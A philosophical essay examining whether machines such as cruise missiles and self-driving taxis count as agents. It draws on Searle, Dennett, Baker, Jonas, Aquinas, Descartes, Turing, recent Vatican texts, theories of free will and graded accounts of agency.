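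Searle's argument is meant to cover any computer program, including the software in a self-driving car. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions about a story, and by following the rules he hands back good answers in Chinese. They think he understands the language, but he doesn't understand a word. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some researchers replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing.

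Suppose the man in Searle's Chinese room works through a self-driving taxi's software by hand, impossibly fast. He receives numbers from the cameras and sends back numbers that turn the wheels. The taxi goes round a fallen tree and reaches the airport. He doesn't know that he is driving and has no wish to go to the airport. This shows only that the goal isn't his, because the taxi as a whole still corrects its route until it arrives. Searle would presumably reply that only the passenger wanted to get there.

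Searle also argues that if we refused to distinguish real intentionality from the as-if kind, everything would have a mind. A dropped stone would "want" to reach the centre of the Earth. This is a good reply to anyone who ascribes desires to whatever obeys a law of nature, but a missile corrects its course when something pushes it aside, and a stone doesn't. Searle's other example is harder to answer. An article in a pharmacology journal calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" because it senses how much food it contains and what kind, and adjusts how fast the food moves through. That is goal-directed behaviour, yet few people would say that a gut wants anything. If the gut lacks something that agents have, the reason can't be that its goal came from a user, because no user gave it one.

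### The coin slot and the sleeper's robot

Dennett denies that anything, including people, has the kind of original intentionality Searle describes. His argument from the mid-1980s begins with the coin slot on an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a certain state and accepts the coin. It sometimes goes into the same state for a worthless metal slug, and we call that a mistake. Then somebody ships the device to Panama, where a drinks company picks it because it also accepts quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same stock as quarters for some years. The state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and a US quarter now counts as a slug, although nothing inside the device has changed.

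Searle could accept all of that, since it concerns a vending machine. Dennett then imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and can survive until then only by hibernating in a capsule. She can't rely on her descendants to look after the capsule, so she builds a giant robot around it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and work out when to cooperate with other robots. Because she will be unconscious, the robot must also make its own plans, some of which may take a century. It may act against her interests, for example if another robot persuades it to adopt a different mission. Anyone who thinks artefacts can have only derived intentionality has to say that this robot never really decides anything.

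But people seem to be in much the same position. Dennett borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines, which natural selection built to carry genes into the future. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If a thing gets its purposes from whatever designed it, those purposes are derived.
2. Natural selection designed human beings, and our purposes come from it.
3. So human purposes are derived.
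4. Human purposes are nevertheless our own.
5. So a purpose can be derived and still be a thing's own.

Searle could object to the second premise. The missile's target derives from the navy's wishes, but genes have no wishes, and Dennett himself insists that natural selection has no foresight, so nobody was there to give us a purpose. Dennett replies that natural selection still favours things for some reasons and not others. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic noise, although nothing in the process represented that reason. He also thinks the chain of derived purposes has to end somewhere, and would rather it ended in a blind process than in an unexplained power of human minds.

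The objection may be right about the word "derived", but it gives little support to the claim that a goal must belong to whoever or whatever supplied it. A thirsty woman didn't choose to want water and had no part in the long history that made her want it, but the thirst is still hers.

When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the signal from its eye could be read as a false report of an approaching fly or an accurate report of something small and dark moving. Dennett thinks we can choose between such readings only by asking what the signal is for, and that where two answers are equally well supported, neither is the correct one. He accepts that this holds for human thoughts too, which is why many philosophers resist his view.

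### A typed target and a learned skill

If a clerk swaps two digits in the target coordinates, the missile may fly towards a farm that nobody wants it to hit, much as a badly wired torpedo may home in on the submarine that fired it. But the farm isn't the missile's own goal in any richer sense, because someone could send it to the intended depot by correcting the digits and changing nothing else in the missile.

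The taxi learned how to drive, but its passenger chooses where it goes. Dretske, who thought that learning gives an animal reasons of its own, told Dennett in a letter that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality but couldn't have it at the moment of its creation. On this view, the taxi's forecasts of what pedestrians will do might come to have a meaning of their own, while the destination that a passenger enters would not. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the learning period and what comes after. Waymo's cars more or less have such a line, since the learning ends before the software reaches the road. But it would be odd if training could give the forecasts a meaning of their own and an engineer who wrote in the same numbers by hand could not.

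Learning can also produce goals that nobody chose. Suppose the training happened to favour trips with few left turns, and the taxi now makes long detours to avoid them. No engineer or passenger wanted this, so if a goal belongs to whoever put it there on purpose, this one belongs to nobody. Yet it still doesn't seem to matter to the taxi whether it turns left. People who share that intuition need to explain what would make it matter.

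### A first-person perspective

One answer is that nothing matters to the taxi because there is nobody in there for it to matter to. In 1981, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that computers can't act because they have no first-person point of view. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, reconstructs her argument and strengthens the third premise, because she meant that machines could never act and not just that they don't yet:

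1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Only something with an irreducible first-person perspective can form intentions.
3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

Baker took the second premise from Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention. In that account, someone who intends to do something thinks "I shall do it" and endorses the thought. No description can replace the word "I" in that thought. Oedipus, for example, can sincerely demand that somebody find the killer of Laius because he doesn't realise that he is the killer.

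Similarly, a taxi might receive a message that car 512 must pull over. The message will have no effect unless something links "512" to the taxi's own brakes. Engineers can supply the link by storing the car's number, but Baker would say that this only adds information about a car with a certain number. She defended the third premise by arguing that a program applies rules to separate pieces of input, and that no amount of third-person information forces the step to "I".

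Berkich thinks the second premise is too strong even for people. A caveman who scrambles up a tree when he sees a sabre-toothed tiger does so intentionally, and he might die if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree". On Davidson's account, an action is intentional if a desire and a belief cause it in the right way. Berkich concedes that the belief has to concern the agent itself, but argues that the agent can represent itself without being conscious of itself. The taxi's stored number might then be enough to meet this requirement.

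Berkich also thinks Baker had too narrow an idea of programming. She seems to have pictured something like a wind-up toy car that follows a route someone set by cutting notches in a plastic disc. But machines can sense obstacles, learn from their mistakes, and run programs that other programs wrote. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, and the rovers mapped the ground and chose their own routes. He describes this as intention "of the crudest sort". This criticism is weaker than the one about the caveman. It shows that a machine can get information that no programmer gave it, but Baker could reply that what a rover learns about rocks is still third-person information.

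Baker later changed her position. She distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one that babies and dogs share. A dog that wants its bone digs where it buried it. The dog reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself, and Baker was willing to call it a minimal agent. She also came to think that artefacts are not deficient merely because people made them. On these views, a taxi could be an agent in the way a dog is, unless the dog's point of view depends on having experiences.

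If agency requires experience, neither machine is likely to qualify, but there is no agreed way to check. A machine's statements about itself are poor evidence. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that a language model can produce the words "I respect myself" without having any self-respect. They also think that basic agency doesn't need consciousness, since a bacterium swims towards food and away from poison without being aware of either. Someone who thinks agency requires experience will deny that bacteria act, which seems reasonable. But they can't hold that experience is sufficient for agency, because a patient who wakes during an operation, paralysed by the anaesthetist's drugs, may have terrible experiences and be unable to do anything.

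Conscious experience probably explains why hurting something is wrong better than it explains what pursuing a goal is. An unconscious burglar robot could study a house, wait for the owners to leave, and try the back door if the front was locked. The owners would probably think it was literally trying to get in.

### Something to lose

Jonas instead looked for the difference in being alive. The cyberneticists of 1943 had put torpedoes and animals in the same class because both correct their errors. In 1953, Jonas objected that an organism acts out of concern for its own survival, while a servomechanism (a device that steers itself by feedback) does not. A mouse must keep eating and breathing or it will die, so food is good for the mouse whatever anyone else thinks. A missile can lie in storage for years without doing anything, and it destroys itself when it reaches its supposed goal.

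The taxi is a slightly better candidate for agency if it drives itself to a charger when its battery runs low. But a car with a flat battery is still intact and can be recharged a month later, whereas a starved mouse can't be revived. The taxi also recharges so that it can be useful to passengers, which isn't why a mouse eats.

Formosa and colleagues draw a similar contrast. They argue that a bacterium constantly adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive, whereas AI systems optimise objectives that people specified in advance, and so only appear to have goals. They say that AI systems can't go beyond their programmed objectives, but this doesn't distinguish them from a bacterium, which can't decide to stop looking for food. If the bacterium has a better claim to agency than the taxi, it must be because its activity keeps it in existence, not because it is less rigid.

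The 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde requires an agent to act according to a goal or norm, which raises the same issue. If the system has to generate that norm by maintaining its own metabolism, neither cruise missiles nor self-driving cars qualify as agents. Elena Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts norms that come from people and therefore counts some AI systems as agents in a minimal sense.

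Self-maintenance is easier to check for than experience, because one can see what happens to a thing when it stops working and whether its activity prevents that. But a candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax it burns, and a flame is not an agent. Jonas could exclude the flame because it has no concern for anything. But if concern has to be felt, the criterion is consciousness again, and if it doesn't, he needs another way to distinguish the mouse from the flame. Unlike the mouse, the flame doesn't look for more fuel when it runs out, so the difference may just be goal-directed behaviour, which the missile also has.

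The sleeper's robot is a harder case. It already looks for energy and avoids danger. Suppose its parts also corrode, so that it will fall apart within a week unless it keeps finding metal and making new ones. It would then have about as much to lose as the mouse. Someone who thinks agency requires life could insist on living cells, but would then have to explain why the chemistry matters. They could instead say that the robot is alive in the relevant sense, but then a manufactured thing can be an agent. They might also object that the robot keeps itself going only for the woman's sake, but on Dawkins's description, the mouse's body does the same for its genes.

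The criterion also has trouble with people who act against their own survival. A mother who runs into a burning house for her child is clearly acting. Jonas can reply that only a creature concerned for its own life could come to care so much about another's. That may well be how agency arose on Earth, but something that arose differently might still be able to act.

### Ends of one's own

Many people would say that the missile's goal isn't its own because it can't reconsider whether to hit the depot, whereas the mother could have stayed outside. Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, distinguishes full autonomy from a milder kind, which self-driving cars and autonomous weapons have because people have handed certain decisions over to them. A fully autonomous agent has to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig likewise takes full autonomy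 to include setting one's own goals.

Wheeler builds on Margaret Boden, who treated autonomy as a matter of degree. In her view, a system is more autonomous the more its own past has shaped its behaviour, the more it can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them, and the more its behaviour arises from its own workings rather than a designer's master plan. In one well-known simulation, for example, artificial birds flocked together and flew round obstacles although each followed only three simple rules about its neighbours.

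The missile scores close to zero on all of these criteria. The taxi's training counts to some extent as past experience, but Boden cared about past experience because it makes individuals differ. Two taxis with the same software and sensors will presumably respond alike to the same street, even if one has spent a year in Phoenix and the other is new. Neither the missile nor the taxi can reflect on its purpose.

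Wheeler describes a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, that shows how little control such a car has over its own priorities. An Uber test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle about six seconds before it hit her, and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before the impact, the software determined that emergency braking was necessary, but automatic emergency braking was unavailable because the engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. They had weighed that danger against the danger of failing to brake, and the car could not change their decision.

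Wheeler doesn't think this limitation is permanent. He cites work by Niker and colleagues, who suggest that human brains may take on new values by something like Bayes' rule, which engineers already use in machines. But to revise its values using evidence, a system first needs a standard for what counts as evidence that something is worth wanting. Evidence that a road is closed can change the taxi's route without giving it any reason to stop seeking passengers. If the system must also choose its standard for evidence, it needs a further standard. People face the same regress. They start with standards from their parents and their biology, and use some of them to revise others. To require that the first standard be self-chosen is to demand a strong form of free will.

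Consider a soldier whose commander orders him to hold a bridge. He didn't choose the bridge, doesn't know why it matters, and has obeyed orders since he was a boy without asking whether he should. Yet he is clearly acting when he stacks sandbags, rations his water and moves his gun when the enemy moves. One can reply that he made the order his own by accepting it, since he could have refused. That is true of most soldiers, but suppose his training was so thorough that refusing never occurs to him.

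Formosa and colleagues discuss theories that say a person's values are not authentically hers if she absorbed them under oppression, even if she endorses them on reflection. They suggest that current AI systems resemble people formed under such conditions. The comparison is a good one, but it counts against treating self-chosen ends as a requirement for agency, because oppressed people are obviously agents even though they lack a kind of freedom they ought to have.

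The soldier also cares about other things that an order can conflict with, while the missile has only its target. If his commander orders him to shell his own village, he will probably hesitate, even if he then obeys. A missile given its own ship's coordinates will fly to the ship unless somebody has built in a safeguard. The taxi lies somewhere between them. It won't drive through a crowd to get a late passenger there sooner, so its goals constrain one another, but its makers fixed how it ranks them.

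An observer could test whether a system can revise its goals by telling it that its current goal no longer matters. A soldier who hears that the war is over will normally leave the bridge. A taxi will stop if the passenger cancels the trip, but only because its makers provided for cancellations. A taxi that picked a random destination every hour would in a sense set its own goals, but it would be no more of an agent than one that took passengers, so picking new goals can't be enough. But if the goals have to come from reflection, the criterion excludes dogs and one-year-olds, who plainly pursue goals, so it seems better suited to autonomy than to agency.

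### Whether the makers' goals are part of the machine's agency

Popa agrees that AI systems can pursue goals and even set sub-goals, but holds that the larger goals always belong to the people who design, approve and use the systems. One of Popa's examples is software that monitors a patient's mental health. When the signs are unclear, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the patient to seek help. A description of how the software works won't fully explain this advice, because it also reflects the designers' preference for too many warnings over too few. Popa concludes that human goals partly constitute a machine's agency, and wants them acknowledged partly so that people can't shift the blame to the machine.

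Popa seems right about why the software has this tendency and about what counts as a malfunction. We can tell that the taxi's habit of avoiding left turns is a fault because we know what taxis are for. But to predict that it will go three streets out of its way, we need to know what it steers by, and we would go wrong if we relied on its makers' wishes.

Popa's position also shows that someone can reject premise 4 and still call the taxi an agent. Premise 5 says that anything that acts on goals and knowledge of its own is an agent. If agency is just the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, the argument may not need the words "of its own", and the soldier on the bridge is a reason to drop them. The taxi would then be an agent of a limited kind, which pursues ends that other people chose and can't ask whether they are worth pursuing.

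It is less clear that the other people must still exist. Suppose the woman in the capsule dies in the second century of her journey and the robot has no way of finding out. It goes on collecting fuel, making new parts and bargaining with other robots for another 200 years. Her wishes explain why somebody built it, but nobody now wants what it is doing. A traveller who met it in a narrow valley would still benefit from working out its goals.

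## Souls, free will and religious grounds

The traveller might work out exactly what the robot is trying to do and still think he is the only agent in the valley. He can accept that the robot has its own goals and knowledge but reject premise 5, that anything that acts on its own goals and knowledge is an agent. Many religious thinkers would say the robot also needs a rational soul to be an agent. Some philosophers who don't mention souls would say it needs free will of a kind that no chain of earlier events could produce.

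### Aquinas and the hound

In his *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas defines a soul as whatever makes a living body alive, so plants and dogs have souls too. He holds that only human beings have a rational soul, which gives them intellect and will. He calls an action properly human only if the person is master of it through reason and will. A man who absentmindedly scratches his beard does something, but it isn't a human action in this sense.

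Aquinas also discusses things that reach a goal without reason. An arrow flies to its target because an archer aims it. An animal, unlike an arrow, perceives what it is after, but it doesn't understand it as a goal or consider how its movements will achieve it. Aquinas considers an apparent counterexample. A hound chasing a stag reaches a three-way fork, sniffs at the first two paths, smells nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas replies that clocks also move in an orderly way, and that the reason behind their movements belongs to the clockmaker. Likewise, the hound's behaviour shows the reason of God, who made it.

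The cruise missile resembles the hound when it compares the ground with three strips on its map and rejects two. Aquinas would presumably credit the reasoning to the engineers. That explains why the missile uses this method, but it explains less well why the missile concluded one morning that it was over the western strip, since the engineers knew nothing about the waste heap that misled it.

Aquinas argues that reason can't belong to a physical thing because the human intellect can know the nature of every kind of body. If the intellect were a body, its own nature would interfere with its knowledge of other bodies, just as everything tastes bitter to a feverish man with a bitter fluid on his tongue. This isn't very convincing as it stands, because a self-driving taxi's cameras and computer have no special trouble detecting other cameras and computers. A follower of Aquinas could answer that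 the taxi only sorts particular images, while the intellect grasps what a triangle is, apart from any drawing of one. But he would still have to show that no physical thing could do that.

### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes gave a reason that is easier to check. In part five of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he says that we couldn't tell a machine with the organs and shape of a monkey from a real monkey. He thought animals were themselves machines. But he says there are two ways we could tell a machine that looked like a human being from a real person.

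Descartes thought a machine might produce words, for example crying out that it hurt when someone touched it in a certain place. But it could never arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. It might also do some things better than we do, as a clock keeps time better, but it would fail at others. Descartes called reason a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each kind of action. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to have enough arrangements to deal with everything in life. He concluded that the rational soul can't come from matter, so God must create it specially.

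The missile and the software that drives the taxi fail both of Descartes's tests, but chatbots now do well on the first. Learned software also undermines his explanation of the second, since one network can respond sensibly to situations for which nobody built a separate part. People probably still cope with a wider range of situations than any machine does, but that is a much weaker claim than Descartes's.

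If a machine passed both tests, Descartes's followers would have to say either that it had a soul or that passing doesn't show that something has one. If they gave the second answer, they would have less reason to think that other people have souls, because Descartes used the same tests to tell people from animals.

### The Vatican on machines

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, accepts that AI can produce text that nobody can distinguish from a person's, but objects that Turing's test judges a machine only by its responses, not by how it generates them. According to the note, intelligence in AI means performing tasks, whereas human intelligence belongs to the whole person and includes emotions and moral and religious sensibilities. The note attributes free will to the soul. It holds that spirit and matter together form a single human nature,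 so the soul isn't an immaterial part stored inside the body.

The note accepts that AI can "make certain choices autonomously" and that it pursues goals, which humans ultimately assigned. It quotes Pope Francis, who granted that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics, but thought that only human beings can decide "in their hearts". On this view, the taxi could choose the faster of two streets, but it could not make the kind of decision its passenger makes when she decides to visit her sick father.

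The note concludes that only the human, who exercises freedom and accepts the consequences, is "truly a moral agent", and that "full moral causality" belongs to personal agents and not to artificial ones. This is consistent with calling the taxi an agent in the sense used here, because the note allows that machines pursue goals and denies them moral agency.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, has been blunter. He told AI experts in October 2026 that "Machines are tools, not persons", in the English version in Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. The same speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), repeats a passage from his encyclical of that May, *Magnifica humanitas*, which says that so-called artificial intelligences have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't mature through relationships.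 The encyclical adds that they don't understand what they produce, because they lack an "affective, relational and spiritual perspective", as quoted in Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*.

An atheist could accept all of this except the word "spiritual". Most of Leo's reasons appeal to consciousness or to life, so they share the strengths and weaknesses of those criteria. His remark about bodies fits a chatbot better than a taxi, which has a physical body, but he presumably means a living body that can feel.

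### Spirits in needles and robots

Other traditions attribute spirit to many more things. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2007), writes that Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, recognises vital forces or deities called kami in both organic and inorganic matter, including manufactured things. Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok take up the idea in *Techno-animism in Japan* (2013) and discuss descriptions of the country as a place where people pay little attention to the boundaries between human, animal, spiritual and mechanical beings. The roboticist Masahiro Mori argued on Buddhist grounds, in *The Buddha in the Robot*, that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment.

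Some customs fit this outlook. At an annual ceremony, people thank their worn-out sewing needles and stick them into soft tofu to rest. A Buddhist temple east of Tokyo has held funerals for Sony's robot dogs. Shinto priests purify new cars to protect their drivers.

These traditions do not necessarily regard the car as an agent. Someone can thank a needle without thinking that it sewed the shirt by itself, and a driver who has had her car purified still expects to steer it. Kami may also dwell in rocks and waterfalls, so if the presence of a spirit were enough for agency, a self-driving taxi would have no better claim to it than an ordinary taxi or a boulder. Animism of this kind does show, however, that people can hold a religious view of spirit without reserving it for humans.

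### Turing's theological objection

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing considered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The first, which he called the theological objection, runs like this:

1. Thinking is a function of the immortal soul.
2. God has given an immortal soul to every man and woman, but not to any other animal or to machines.
3. So no animal or machine can think.

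Turing accepted none of this but offered to answer it in theological terms. He argued that although God can't do some things, such as making one equal to two, he could surely give an elephant a soul if he saw fit. We might expect him to do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a better brain to serve the soul's needs. Turing thought the same argument applied to machines, even if it was harder to accept. People who built thinking machines would not be usurping God's power any more than parents are when they have children. Both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

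This is a good answer to the claim that a machine *couldn't* have a soul. But the objection is only that God hasn't given machines souls, and his power to do so doesn't show that he has.

A follower of Aquinas could also reply that if a rational soul is what makes a living human body alive, then putting one into a taxi may be more like making one equal to two than like improving an elephant. God could perhaps turn the taxi's metal into a living body, but then it would no longer be a taxi. Turing's picture of a mansion ready for a soul fits the view that the soul is a separate occupant, which the Vatican's note rejects. But someone who gives this reply can't also say that machines lack souls because God chose not to provide them.

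Turing admitted that theological arguments didn't impress him much, and recalled that people had once quoted the Bible against Copernicus.

### Agent causation

A person can require free will for agency without believing in souls. Suppose that a human taxi driver turns right at the fallen tree, and that everything that happens, including in his brain, follows from earlier events and the laws of nature. His turn was then settled before he was born. He controls neither the laws nor what happened before his birth, so it is hard to see how he could control what follows from them. Philosophers call this the consequence argument. Those who accept it but believe that people are free call themselves libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics.

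Supposing that the turn was a matter of chance doesn't help much. An engineer could connect the self-driving taxi's steering to a Geiger counter, so that nothing determined which way it went. The taxi would then have less control over its route than before. The driver would also seem to have less control if his turn depended on a random event in a nerve cell.

Agent causation is meant to avoid both problems. In *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964), Roderick Chisholm distinguished causation by events from causation by agents. When a staff moves a stone, one event causes another. When a man moves his hand, an event in his brain causes the hand to move, but the man himself causes the event in his brain, and no earlier event makes him do it. Chisholm called each of us "a prime mover unmoved" and compared this to a power that some people ascribe only to God.

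On this doctrine, the missile is clearly not an agent. Each movement of its fins results from a command, which is calculated from a radar reading and a stored map, and the missile itself is not a further cause. The taxi's chain of events is longer, but engineers have no reason to think that the taxi itself is a further cause either.

The philosopher C. D. Broad doubted that the doctrine made sense even for people. The driver who turned at five past eight also existed a minute earlier, so his existence can't explain why he turned when he did. If we say that he turned then because he saw the tree at five past, we are again explaining his action by an event. Chisholm's defenders reply that seeing the tree gave him a reason to turn without causing him to. That may be coherent, but an observer who knows the driver's reasons can predict him just as well without supposing that he is a cause in addition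 to them.

Agent causation also excludes machines less firmly than it first seems to. Timothy O'Connor, one of its defenders, has argued that the power to start actions might emerge in a physical system organised in the right way. If brains can acquire the power this way, anyone who denies that a computer could would have to explain why.

### List's three conditions

List thinks that free will requires much less. He proposes three conditions, which he takes to be necessary and together sufficient:

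- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals, based on states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different things that it could do.
- Causal control: its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

He points out that judges already distinguish people in roughly this way. Someone who plans a crime and carries it out meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who hurts someone doesn't. Judges don't ask whether the planner chose her own upbringing or could have broken the laws of nature.

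List argues that a machine can meet the second condition even if it runs a deterministic program, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose two detours around the tree are equally fast, and the taxi's software breaks the tie by checking whether the last digit of its clock is odd or even. Given the exact contents of its memory, only one route is possible. But a description of what the taxi believes and wants leaves out the digit, and given that description alone, the taxi could take either route. List says that possibility at this level is what matters for free will, provided that treating the system as a chooser is the best way to explain it.

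A libertarian will object that the same is true of dice. If we leave out exactly how someone throws a die, any of six numbers could come up, and nobody thinks the die is free. List can reply that a die fails the first condition, because it has no goals. But the libertarian wants to know whether the driver could have gone left with everything in the world exactly as it was, and List's answer leaves that possibility out. He cites work by Carstensen and colleagues in support of the common idea that a free choice requires more than one possible course of action. They also report that both dualists and physicalists take free will to be incompatible with determinism, so many people may have a stronger kind of possibility in mind than his. But in a survey of professional philosophers that List mentions, almost 60% said that free will and determinism are compatible.

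Being able to do otherwise doesn't require being unpredictable. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he still chooses. Similarly, the cyclist can predict the taxi's right turn, but that is no evidence that the taxi lacked a choice.

A state causally controls a system's action only if the system wouldn't have acted as it did without that state, and would act the same way with it in similar circumstances. The Uber test car in Tempe seems to have failed the second condition, because it detected the need to brake but couldn't act on it. A car whose brakes reliably respond to what it detects would come closer to meeting it.

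List doesn't say that any existing system has free will, and the missile probably fails the first condition. But he answers the objection that a self-driving car only reacts, doing nothing until someone gives it a destination. He suggests that the car might have a form of free will while it is driving and be like a hibernating animal the rest of the time. This would be a modest kind of free will. List thinks that great apes plausibly have it too, and that it isn't enough for moral responsibility, which also requires moral understanding.

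Whether to call this "free will" is partly a matter of words. People certainly have what List describes, some machines could have it, and an engineer could investigate much of it. Libertarian freedom would be a deeper difference between people and machines if people have it, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Two identical taxis

Suppose that God takes up Turing's suggestion and gives a soul to one of two identical self-driving taxis. If the soul doesn't affect how the taxi drives, no passenger or engineer could tell which one has it. If it does, the wheels must sometimes turn in a way that the computer's operation doesn't explain, and the engineer could look for that. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised a similar problem with Descartes in 1643, asking how an immaterial soul could move a body. Nobody has found such unexplained movements in human brains, but nobody has traced a whole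 brain closely enough to rule them out.

Aquinas would say the example is wrong to treat the soul as an extra force. His view therefore avoids Elisabeth's question, but it also means that measuring forces can never reveal a rational soul in a taxi or a person.

Defenders of these doctrines can answer that they were trying to say what an agent is, not how to identify one. A forged banknote may be so good that no examination of the paper could expose it, but it is still a forgery because the central bank didn't issue it. This seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a criterion of agency must also be a test. But with the banknote we know what other evidence would settle the question, such as a record of serial numbers. Someone who claims that *this* taxi has no soul, and not just that agents need souls, needs some evidence about the taxi.

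Claims about which things have souls usually come from religious tradition, and traditions disagree. Even members of the same church can disagree. Aquinas and Descartes were both Catholics who believed in the rational soul, but Aquinas thought dogs had souls and Descartes thought they were machines. A Shinto priest and a cardinal who disagree about a robot have no procedure for settling the matter comparable to the seabed studies that eventually settled whether continents move, which both sides accepted as relevant. Part of their disagreement may be only apparent, since a kami (a Shinto spirit) isn't a rational soul, but that distinction doesn't settle whether a self-driving taxi is an agent.

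The disagreement gives someone who belongs to neither tradition little reason to prefer one verdict to the other, though there may still be a right answer.

### Judging by kind

People often apply the soul criterion without examining the case. They reason that humans have rational souls and machines don't, so the taxi, being a machine, isn't an agent. If the only reason given for saying that machines have no souls is that they are machines, the argument assumes its conclusion. It would apply equally to the sleeper's robot or any other possible machine. Descartes avoided this by giving an independent reason to expect machines to fail where people succeed.

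The Vatican has a serious reason for judging beings by their kind. It says that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements, and that unborn children, unconscious patients and suffering old people have the same dignity as everyone else. A test of individual abilities might exclude them. Many people who don't share the theology will agree that excluding them would be terrible.

But the argument is about dignity, which doesn't depend on agency, as the example of the newborn baby showed. If we also judged agency by the kind of being something is, we would have to say either that an unconscious patient is acting or that belonging to the right kind isn't enough for agency.

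### Untestable claims on both sides

The strong claim that agency requires nothing more than meeting the predictive criterion is metaphysical, as is the claim that agency requires a soul. People can test predictive power, but no experiment can show that nothing else is needed. Someone who believes in rational souls can accept the result of every prediction contest and still say that something is missing. The objection that nobody can test for a soul therefore gives no special support to the strong claim, which is also untestable.

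An untestable claim can still be true. Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he died, and nobody will ever find out which. The claim that agents need souls could be true in the same way.

These replies show only that the doctrine of the soul could be true, while its defenders want to show that it is true. The claim that every parking meter has a soul is equally hard to test, and hardly anyone believes it, so people evidently need some positive reason to accept such claims. A Catholic may find one in the authority of the Church or in Aquinas's arguments about the intellect. Someone who finds neither persuasive can reasonably prefer the account that assumes less, though no observation of the taxi has proved it. She would have to change her mind if people turned out to do something that no arrangement of physical parts could do, and Descartes thought ordinary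 conversation was an example.

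## Degrees of agency and responsibility for harm

People who disagree about souls can still agree that a self-driving taxi does more by itself than a cruise missile, and that a four-year-old can do more than either. A yes-or-no criterion misses these differences. Perhaps agency is several abilities that come in different combinations, rather than a single property. This matters most after an accident, when people want to know whether the machine is the kind of agent that can be at fault and, if it isn't, who is.

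### From basic to responsible agency

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, sorts agents by what they can do, at least within some limited domain:

- Basic agency is pursuing goals on the basis of representations. An example from the philosopher Philip Pettit is a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- Principled agency is pursuing goals within rules, as a footballer tries to score without handling the ball.
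- Supervised and deferential agency is principled agency under an authority, such as a referee, who can stop the agent or take over.
- Responsible agency adds the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct, and to defend the conduct or change it in reply.

The table gives Nyholm's verdicts on the car, the child and the adult. He doesn't discuss cruise missiles, so the entries in that column are inferred from his definitions.

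| Kind of agency | Cruise missile | Self-driving car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential | Supervised, if it has a satellite link | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act unsupervised |
| Responsible | No | No | No | Yes |

To explain the missile's second entry, suppose planners draw its route around a hospital. The missile avoids the hospital only because it follows the route. If it drifted off course, it would have no rule against flying over the building. A self-driving taxi that will not cross a solid line, even when crossing would be quicker, does have a rule that limits how it pursues its goal.

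A recent Tomahawk therefore has a supervisor but hardly any rules. This suggests that rule-following and supervision are separate, not successive steps on a single scale.

### Five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, does without a ladder and scores each system separately on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is minimal if ascribing goals helps people predict or understand the system. It is high if the system represents how valuable various outcomes are and uses this to choose an action, instead of repeating actions that have worked before.
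- Autonomy is minimal if the system can set itself going, and high if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers put in.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without somebody else's help.
- Planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time. It requires the system to have learned that some things are worth doing for what they lead to.
- Intentionality, in Dung's sense, is acting for reasons. He thinks it is enough for this that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether there are other ways.

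Only goal-directedness is necessary for agency. A robot that moved at random might keep itself running and have large effects on its surroundings, but it wouldn't be an agent. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, is still an agent because she scores high on everything except efficacy.

Dung doesn't rate missiles or cars. On what is publicly known about them, their profiles would look roughly like this:

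| Dimension | Cruise missile | Self-driving taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it corrects its course towards stored coordinates | Higher: it compares possible paths before taking one |
| Autonomy | Very low: it waits for a launch and learns nothing | Moderate: it waits for a destination, but learned much of its driving |
| Efficacy | High, but lower if people can redirect it | High, but lower if people monitor and assist it |
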